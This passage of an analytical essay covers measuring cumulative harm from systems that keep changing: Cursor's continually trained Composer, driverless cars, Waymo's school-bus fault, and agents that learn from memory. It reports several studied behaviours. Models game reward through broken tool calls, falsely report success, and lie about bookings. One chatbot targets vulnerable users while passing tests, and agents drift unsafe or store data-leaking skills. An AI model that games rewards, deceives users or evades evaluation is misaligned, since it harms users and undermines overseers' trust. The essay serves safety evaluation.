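Ordinary training can produce these broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Suppose valid attempts at one kind of task fail nine times out of ten. Each failure makes the model slightly less likely to attempt such a task with a valid call. Broken calls never reach the training program, so nothing makes them less likely, and their share grows. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. It did not say how it found the problem.

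Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, which is often the case. In the Tab example, making a suggestion becomes better than staying silent once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward, which Cursor did not explain, kept the incentive from ever switching to favor edits. Without a change to the reward, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

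These faults probably wasted people's time more than they endangered anyone. Nobody outside Cursor can calculate the total harm, because the company did not say how long either fault lasted or how many users it affected. A fault that lasted a week could have spanned more than 30 checkpoints. Cursor also did not say whether its pre-release tests had detected either one.

### Do real users expose cheating?

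Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real people use the model. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, but a developer who needs working software will object, so Jackson and colleagues describe each attempt to game the reward as a kind of bug report.

There is some truth to this, because simulated users are a crude substitute for real ones. A researcher on Composer says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment. Its good behaviour there may then not carry over to real use. Developers also complain often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent, users interrupted the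 agent or pushed back in about half of their prompts.

Cursor's two examples support the argument less well. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Cursor noticed that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring a statistic, which it could also have done in a simulation. It caught other odd behaviours that way while training Composer 2 on simulated tasks. The model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct this without first exposing customers to it.

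Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it by definition produces a better model. That condition may not hold, because some harms leave the user happy. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. A developer who believes a false report has no reason to complain. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a developer who discovers the truth a month later will have little effect on the reward.

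Other harms fall on people who never use Composer. If an online shop's code has a security hole, the shop's customers may lose their data, and they can't mark an edit as bad. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code developers saved to their projects, and also measured how much of the agents' output developers kept.

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of agent's code kept | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
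|---|---|---|
| Agent, almost entirely | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| Agent and human together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Human only | – | 0.12 |

Developers kept the most code in the sessions that produced the most flaws. The sessions also differed in other ways, and Baumann and colleagues note that developers may keep more code because it suits the task better or because they check it less. But the fact that developers kept an edit is poor evidence that the code is safe, and a model trained to get more of its edits kept could become more dangerous while its reward rises.

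Real users can expose some kinds of cheating, mainly the kinds that get in their way, but the cheating harms them until someone at Cursor recognises the pattern.

### What training on approval has done elsewhere

Researchers had studied the risks of this kind of training before Cursor applied it to Composer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to say it had booked a trip when the booking tool had failed. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement.

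In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward such advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and to behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model filter out problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant replaced its lies with subtle attempts to talk users out of travelling.

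These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Evidence from real users has come since, including from GPT-4o. A team at Meta trained chatbots partly to attract heart reactions, then tested them on real users with at least a million prompts per version (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more than the baseline. It also learned to end conversations for no reason, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% for the baseline. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower, and its safety score fell too.

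The researchers found the habit by reading replies; users had not exposed it. Anyone who judged the test by hearts alone would have chosen the worst of the three versions. This is the strongest evidence here against Cursor's argument, although a heart is a weaker signal than a developer's decision to keep an edit.

*CharacterFlywheel (2026)*, about a chatbot in public use, concludes that models predicting user reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward for online learning. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up to early clarifying questions, so the reward favoured wordy answers over questions, which is the opposite of Composer's fault. The team still used predicted reactions, but only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

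The general prediction from 2024 that models trained on approval will learn to game it has therefore held true with real people. It is less clear whether such models also single out vulnerable users. Neither Meta nor Cursor reports this, but an average over all users would hardly show it. The risk could grow if Cursor tailors Composer to particular organisations, which it says it is exploring. Each organisation would then have its own series of versions, and evaluators would learn little about any of them from testing the general model.

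### A 1% risk, 1,750 times a year

One release every five hours comes to 1,752 a year. Suppose that 5% of new versions are harmful and that the tests miss a fifth of those. Each cycle then has a 1% chance of releasing a harmful version, which gives about 17 harmful releases a year. A company with the same tests and four releases a year would have one every 25 years. (The percentages are invented, and Cursor says only that it can release this often.)

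The comparison is a little unfair to Cursor, because a bad version may last only five hours. If every fault disappeared with the next release, both companies would spend 1% of the year serving a harmful version. Releasing more often would make the bad periods more frequent but shorter, without changing their expected total.

Faults probably last longer than that, however. Each version starts from the weights of the one before, and a flaw in the reward keeps pushing the model in the same direction until someone corrects it. Suppose each fault lasts a week. The chance that at least one is present at any given moment is then

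$$1-0.99^{168/5}\approx 0.29$$

since a week has 168 hours. Users would face a harmful version for about 105 days a year. At the company with four releases, which also needs a week to remove a fault, the average would be about seven hours a year. For a system that changes this often, finding faults quickly matters at least as much as testing each version well.

A 1% risk per release may be too high an estimate, since five hours of learning changes a model much less than three months does. But small changes can add up, as in the bio-creep seen in medical algorithms. If the harm rate rose by a thousandth of its current value with each release, no test would detect the difference between one version and the next. After a year of releases every five hours, the rate would be 5.8 times as high. Cursor should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

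Under an approval budget as strict as the one in the medical simulations, 0.2 bad approvals in 15 months, each release could have at most about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being bad. Testing on a set of coding tasks is very unlikely to show that the risk is that low.

### What Cursor would need to log

To report cumulative harm, Cursor would need each version's exposure and harm rate. For security flaws, a natural measure of exposure is the number of lines of code that users keep. Suppose users keep 10 million lines from a version that is live for five hours, and it introduces 0.52 flaws per 1,000 lines where the previous version introduced 0.47. That is 500 more flaws than the previous version would have introduced in the same amount of code, and users probably wouldn't complain about them that day.

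This requires labeling every edit with the model version that wrote it and the system prompt and tools in use. Cursor already tracks whether edits survive, so it must have part of this record. With the labels, it could trace a flaw found in June back to a version from January. Cursor would also need to run the same checks on a random sample of each version's work, looking for flaws, false reports of success and destructive commands, and to know how often those checks are wrong.

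Cursor should also keep old versions so that it can test them again when it learns of a new kind of harm. *Position*, which uses Tab as a model of continual learning, recommends treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned" while keeping a fallback policy ready. Without distinct versions, nobody can work out which users a fault affected, though the approach may suit the engineers who run the training. The old versions would take up too little storage to justify discarding them. The changes from one training step of Composer 2, a model with about a trillion weights, compress to a few gigabytes. If each release needed five gigabytes, a year of releases would total about nine terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

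The record should also include a comparison with a fixed older version. Cursor could leave a small random group of users on that version, or run it on a sample of the same requests. Cursor should also count the training examples it discards, since the broken tool calls were hidden among them. It should record when each fault began, when staff noticed it and when the last affected user received a corrected version.

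A case at SpaceX's AI business shows why such records matter. In July 2026 a separate coding tool, also called Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data in one test of a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many users were affected, which versions had uploaded their code, or how long the company had stored it. Users' reactions could not have revealed this harm, because the tool could do the task well while uploading the data. Cursor's own log should therefore hold as little customer code as possible, and most of the totals need only counts for each version.

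## Driverless cars: harm during improvement against harm from waiting

Anyone adding up the harm that driverless cars do while they improve also has to estimate the harm from waiting. If a company delays a car that is safer than a human driver, people die in crashes that the car would have avoided, whereas customers lose some time if it delays a better coding model.

### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, compares road deaths under three policies. One lets the public buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others make people wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

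In simplified form, the number of deaths in year $t$ is

$$D_t = M_t\,\big[(1-s_t)\,h_t + s_t\,a_t\big]$$

where $M_t$ is the total number of miles people travel, $s_t$ is the share of those miles in driverless cars, and $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the death rates per mile for human drivers and driverless cars. The user chooses how fast driverless cars spread and improve, whether ordinary cars also get safer, whether people travel more once they needn't drive, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model predicts none of these things and only works out what the user's assumptions imply.

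RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares early and late release of driverless cars under 500 combinations of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the near term under most combinations, and in the long term under all of them. In one example, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of travel after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of travel in 30 years, because buyers trust them sooner. They save 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars improve quickly because they drive more miles in more varied conditions, and the developers learn from those miles.

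### A small version

Suppose human drivers in some country would kill 10,000 people every five years, and the amount of travel never changes. The number of lives saved in each five-year period is 10,000 × the driverless share of travel × the improvement in safety over human drivers. Under early release, driverless cars start 10% safer than human drivers and become 90% safer after ten years on the road. Under late release, developers take 15 years to make the cars 90% safer in testing, and the cars then spread faster, to 20%, 50% and 80% of travel.

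| Years | Early release: share of travel | Early release: safer by | Early release: lives saved | Late release: lives saved | Early release with a freeze: lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5% | 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6–10 | 15% | 50% | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 11–15 | 30% | 90% | 2,700 | 0 | 1,350 |
| 16–20 | 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,350 |
| 21–25 | 65% | 90% | 5,850 | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| 26–30 | 80% | 90% | 7,200 | 7,200 | 4,500 |
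| Total | | | 21,050 | 13,500 | 10,700 |

Early release saves 7,550 more lives than late release. The last column changes only one assumption, that a widely reported crash in year ten leads legislators to hold the cars at 15% of travel for a decade, after which growth resumes where it left off. In that case, late release saves 2,800 more lives than early release, even though the early cars were safer than human drivers throughout.

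This also explains why waiting never saved more lives than early release in RAND's long-term results. If a car is safer than a human driver from the day it goes on sale, replacing human driving with it saves lives, so waiting can save more only if early release causes more deaths in later years. A backlash or a large stock of old cars that nobody can upgrade could do that. Extra travel could also offset the gain in safety. If a car is only 10% safer, an 11% increase in driving cancels the benefit.

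Kalra accepts the point about backlash. She says the right time for release is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

### Whose deaths the total leaves out of sight

Suppose the developers' tests were wrong, and the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers for the first ten years, causing 2,000 extra deaths. If everything else in the table stayed the same, early release would still result in 4,750 fewer deaths than late release over 30 years. Most of the people it saved would be alive in the third decade, and some of them wouldn't have been born when the 2,000 died.

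Those 2,000 deaths would also happen mainly in the few cities where companies launched their cars. A lower total can also hide a shift in deaths from one kind of road user to another. If human drivers would have killed 70 people in vehicles and 30 on foot, and driverless cars kill 45 of each, total deaths fall by 10%, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, rise by half. An evaluator should ask for deaths and injuries by city and by type of road user in every period, alongside the total.

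### Objections and replies

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the objection that a company whose cancer drug killed patients in a trial could not excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The analogy is right about consent and oversight, which drug trials require. But medical regulators approve drugs with fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough, so it is legitimate to compare a system's harm with what would have happened without it. The objection is a better argument for outside monitoring of early fleets than for waiting.

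A more practical difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a new car is 10% less deadly than a human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American death rate at about one per 100 million miles. Developers would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their cars match it. They would need roughly 60 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting a 10% improvement. A regulator could instead use injuries or minor crashes, which are far more common, but would have to assume that deaths fall with them.

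Critics can also point out that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the study. The model's assumptions are public, so a sceptic can change them and see how the results change, as in the table above.

RAND's most questionable assumption is that cars improve steadily. In both of its examples cars only get safer, but a real update can make a car worse at something it used to do properly.

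### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes the best data on how driverless cars perform. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas, adjusting for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
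|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury benchmark adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. The benchmark reflects how people drive now, including drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

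So far the gains have extended to pedestrians and cyclists, and to each city measured. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This record strongly supports letting these particular cars drive. Waymo also cites the RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology, but Waymo's results provide little evidence about the policy of releasing cars that are only 10% safer.

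The figures for severe crashes rest on very few events: the published percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be nearly three times the observed rate, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark. Deaths alone are too rare to judge. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the national rate for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish them separately.

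### What pooling hides

Most of Waymo's analysis combines all the miles its cars have driven without a driver, whatever software they were running. Waymo argues that separating the miles by software version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool data when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the technology as a whole, but it makes a bad software release very hard to detect.

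If one release doubled the rate of injury crashes for eight weeks, at two million miles a week, the cars would have about 22 such crashes over those 16 million miles instead of 11. Counting those miles separately would give a clear warning, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 crashes per million miles.

Subtracting one edition of the data from the next recovers some of the detail. In Waymo's figures through March 2026, the injury crash rate was 0.71 per million miles over 220.6 million miles. The next edition implies about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles added, a rate of 0.53. The lower rate may not mean rapid improvement, because the implied human benchmark for the added miles is also lower, about 3.2 instead of 3.9. Waymo may have driven more in places where people crash less, or it may have revised the benchmark. Waymo's rate was 82% below the benchmark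 in the earlier data and 83% below it in the added miles. Those three months may also include several software releases, so the figures can't show how any one release performed.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. Some of its recent faults occurred there. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of the cars drove into closed construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they could enter closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

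### School buses in Austin

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. In one case, according to a letter from the Austin school district that NPR (2025) quoted, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Nobody has reported a collision from these incidents, so they don't count toward the crash rates above.

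Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

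| Date | What happened | Austin district's running count |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the 20 August release widely | |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix across its fleet | |
| 20 November | The district complains to Waymo | 19 |
| Early December | The district reports another violation, on 1 December | 20 |
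| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district reports more violations | 24 |
| Late January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation | |
| 6 November | NHTSA begins a review of whether the fix worked | |

The recall did not bring any cars back to a workshop. Waymo owns them all and had already updated them.

Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first incident it knows of, which happened on 22 September. The school district was slower to notice the violations. Its bus drivers had not reported any, and it found them only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review video from its bus cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without cameras on its buses might never have learned of the violations.

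The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and was still asking in January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Under a violation budget of zero for passing school buses, Waymo would have had to stop driving at those times until it could show that it had fixed the fault.

### Did the fix work?

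Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district pointed out that five violations happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. But the rollout only began that day, so some of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old version. Sorting the incidents by software version instead of by date would settle this.

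The violation on 1 December needs another explanation, because every car had the fix by then. There may have been an older fault, since Fox 7 Austin reports that the district's count goes back to the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo deployed the faulty release widely.

A violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, describes a car that stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus. No correction to the car's own decision-making would have prevented this, so a count of violations by software version should also record changes to the instructions and tools that remote staff use.

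In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since has been much longer, so a fair comparison depends on how often the cars met a stopped bus in each period. The figures below are invented.

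| Software | Violations | Stopped buses encountered | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the faulty release | 2 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Faulty release | 16 | 8,000 | 2.0 |
| After the fix | 24 | 48,000 | 0.5 |

The fix cut the violation rate by three-quarters, even though 24 of the 42 violations came after it. It removed the new fault but not the older one. The count of 24 can't show whether the fix worked unless we also know how many stopped buses the fixed cars met. If they had met only 12,000, their rate would have been 2.0 per 1,000, the same as before the fix.

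Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that even the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but police do not cite every violation (the incident on 22 September led to no citation), and few school buses run in the summer. The number of stopped school buses its cars have encountered would be more informative. If the faulty release passed 2 in every 1,000 stopped buses, 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

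NHTSA's review does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### What crash reports record about versions

A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. After one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without touching anything, because that is not a crash.

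On the original reporting form, companies entered the version of the automated system, but they could keep it from the public as confidential business information. Even if every version were public, the crash reports alone would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for each one, because they do not include the miles each version drove. Waymo's downloadable files (Waymo, 2025) list miles by location and link its crashes to the federal reports, but they do not divide the miles by software release. Other companies disclose less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied crashes across the industry, it could calculate a rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage for the other companies.

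NHTSA can demand much more information during an investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent that December, the agency asked Waymo for the exact software and hardware version in every school-bus incident, the version before and after each relevant change, and the date of the change. It also asked how many times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus. These counts measure exposure, which crash reports lack, but a single total for each car combines encounters from every version it has run. To find out whether the November fix worked, NHTSA would also need the date of each encounter or the version the car was running at the time.

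## Agents that remember and modify themselves

A driverless car's behaviour changes when the company installs an update, so investigators can try to sort its mistakes by software version. An AI agent that keeps notes on its work can behave differently from one task to the next without any update. Two copies of the same release can also come to behave differently, so investigators may learn little about one copy by testing another.

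### Three ways to change without a new release

Pacchiardi and colleagues divide this kind of learning into three levels, according to what changes. At the lowest level, the context changes, which is the text of the current session that the model reads before each reply. A long conversation can make a model refuse less often, but the effect ends with the session. The next level is stored memory, which lasts between sessions and includes notes, files and skills (saved instructions for recurring tasks). At the highest level, experience changes the model's weights. Cursor's updates every few hours come close to this, but a company trains and releases each version.

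One formula covers all three. After turn $t$ of session $s$, the system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$, which contains everything it has kept: the conversation, its notes and its weights. Its reply to an input $x$ is a random draw from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\,x)$$

Each exchange with a learning system alters $z$, which stays fixed in a frozen system. The change in $z$ alters the next reply, which may alter what the user asks for next. The full state is too large to inspect, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead track a behavioural profile of what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses. They call the profile's path over time a trajectory. Their central point is that copies with different users and tasks follow different trajectories.

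*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated society of language-model agents, giving an ordinary agent the memories of a strongly authoritarian one was enough to shift the ordinary agent's scores on personality tests.

### A thousand copies

Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of an agent, each with its own memory, and each copy handles 1,000 tasks a month. All the copies are equally safe at release, but a few months later their harm rates differ as follows.

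| Copies | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Harms that month | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 0.1 | 98 | 8% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 12% |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |
| All 1,000 | 1.2 | 1,248 | 100% |

The average is about one harm in 800 tasks, but five customers have an agent that does harm in one task out of five. If the safety limit is 2 harms per 1,000 tasks, the company meets it on average. Checking each copy separately gives a very different result. With $h_i$ as the harm rate of copy $i$ per 1,000 tasks and $d$ as the limit,

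$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{1000}\sum_i h_i-d\Big)=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \sum_i\max(0,\;h_i-d)=1{,}110$$

The good copies offset the bad ones in the average, just as safe episodes offset unsafe ones in a signed total. The five worst copies account for 990 of the 1,110 violations.

If a company gives each of its 1,000 customers a separate copy of an agent and five of the copies learn harmful behavior, testing a random sample is a poor way to find them. A sample of 50 would miss all five about 77% of the time, and an evaluator would have to test about 450 copies to have a 95% chance of including even one. Running a quick automatic check on every copy and then testing the suspicious ones thoroughly would work better. The company could keep the copies from diverging by having them all share one memory, but then a single bad lesson would reach all 1,000 customers.

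### What agents learn from ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves. One coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

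In another experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. A copy that never met this customer might have stayed safe for much longer, so five copies in a thousand could plausibly go wrong this way. However, this is a single case, and each test used only ten queries.

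Changing the weights did damage more gradually. Shao and colleagues let models invent coding problems and train on their own solutions for 200 steps. The models' scores on a safety test drifted downwards, even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

In another test, agents wrote a software tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of these second tasks. The test had no before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the unsafe behavior came from reusing the tool.

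Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### Separating memory from a changing workload

Most of these experiments compare an agent before and after it learns. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also counted violations as the agent learned. Agents with memory and one without answered the same 1,867 emails, taken from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the energy company, as the company approached collapse. The running total of violations rose even for the agent without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive, so the useful figure is the gap between its total and those of the agents with memory. The agents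 with memory consistently had more violations.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved each agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested every saved copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the copies learn from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory had answered safely and the unsafe content came from the stored records. A typical failure would be an assistant in a medical office using one patient's records to answer another patient. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several designs that search widely through old records, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent messages. These rates are much higher than an office should expect, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run.

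The counts came from an automated judge that was often wrong. In an audit, human reviewers agreed with it on about 81 of the 161 replies it had flagged as unsafe because of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every measurement equally and so cannot create a trend. That argument does not extend to the comparison with the memoryless agent, because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe replies from agents with memory and only 4.5% from those without. But the human reviewers also found more unsafe replies with memory, 177 out of 855 compared with 83. A separate test on coding agents needed no judge because it searched their output for planted passwords. Violations rose with the amount of stored memory in all seven combinations of model and platform.

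A harmful skill that an agent saves from one user can also cause harm later, when someone else uses the agent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. When someone later makes an innocent request for the standard scripts, the agent installs the leaking script again. The study used 25 sequences of 21 tasks, 525 in all. In each sequence, the first 18 tasks alternated between malicious and harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session where only the saved skills remained.

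Mao and colleagues scored the 18 learning tasks separately from the last three, so their results cover harm both during learning and afterwards. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. Checking each skill both when the agent wrote it and when it retrieved it for a later task cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

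### SafeCoEvo: 1,024 tasks in a row

An agent can also learn to be safer. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the model that performs the tasks fixed and let the safety system around it learn. The system revised its written rules, memories and permissions after every task. It also included a guard, a separate model that judges whether an action is risky, which the researchers retrained after the first 512 tasks. The agent met 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and could use only what it had learned from earlier ones, so the published unsafe rates include the harm done while learning. Those rates convert to the following approximate counts:

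| What learned | Unsafe outcomes, tasks 1–512 | Unsafe outcomes, tasks 513–1,024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 139 | 152 | 291 |
| Rules only | 97 | 87 | 184 |
| Rules and guard | 97 | 46 | 143 |

Learning prevented about half of the unsafe outcomes. The share of tasks completed also rose from 44% to 76%, so the improvement did not come from the agent refusing everything. But two-thirds of the remaining harm occurred in the first half of the stream.

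Cheng and colleagues then switched learning off and tested the system on 300 new tasks. The unsafe rate was 7.67%, or 5.67% after they had retrained the guard on the whole stream. At 7.67%, 1,024 tasks would produce 79 unsafe outcomes, little more than half of the 143 that occurred during learning. The new tasks were probably not much easier, because the same model without any protection failed on about 75% of each set.

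The main reason for caution is that the safety system in the benchmark received feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been unsafe. In practice, a company whose agent leaks a password may not find out for months, if ever.

### Forecasting trouble and counting harm

Nobody can run a full set of safety tests on every copy after every task. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two tools to address this. The first is a sandbox in which evaluators put copies through long simulated histories before release. Evaluators would script some histories, including attacks. In others, simulated users would react to the agent, or the agent would choose its own next task. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause learning and test the copy's profile. This would show how often ordinary use makes a copy unsafe and how easily an attacker could make one unsafe.

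The other tool is a monitor trained on those histories. It would predict a copy's later profile from the copy's current state and the inputs it is about to receive, and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a more modest version, which uses a request and the memories the agent has retrieved for it to predict whether the reply will be a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the simulated medical office and 98.4% in the simulated university office, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its alarms in the medical office and three in five in the university office were false. It predicts only the next reply, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues want forecasts over many sessions.

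Forecasting an unsafe state is different from adding up the harm on the way to it. Suppose copy A does 200 harms a week for nine weeks and then recovers, while copy B is harmless for nine weeks and does 200 harms in the tenth. A perfect forecast of week ten would flag only B, although A has done 1,800 harms and B 200. If $b_t$ is a copy's profile in week $t$, $U$ is the set of unsafe profiles, $n_t$ is the number of tasks and $h(b_t)$ is the harm rate, the two quantities are

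$$\Pr(b_T\in U) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\,h(b_t)\Big]$$

An operator needs the forecast to decide when to intervene and the total harm to judge whether the system was worth deploying. The sandbox could supply both if evaluators multiplied the harm rate at each test by the number of tasks until the next test and added the results.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that two obstacles could make their plan fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in long-range weather forecasting. If the difference between two copies grows by 10% with each update, it is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 updates. A monitor that worked in the sandbox could then fail on real copies. The other is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every copy in the sandbox might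 settle into a safe pattern while a copy in real use, after an unusual history, settles into a dangerous one. Researchers can prove that either problem exists by finding one example, but they cannot rule it out with any number of good runs.

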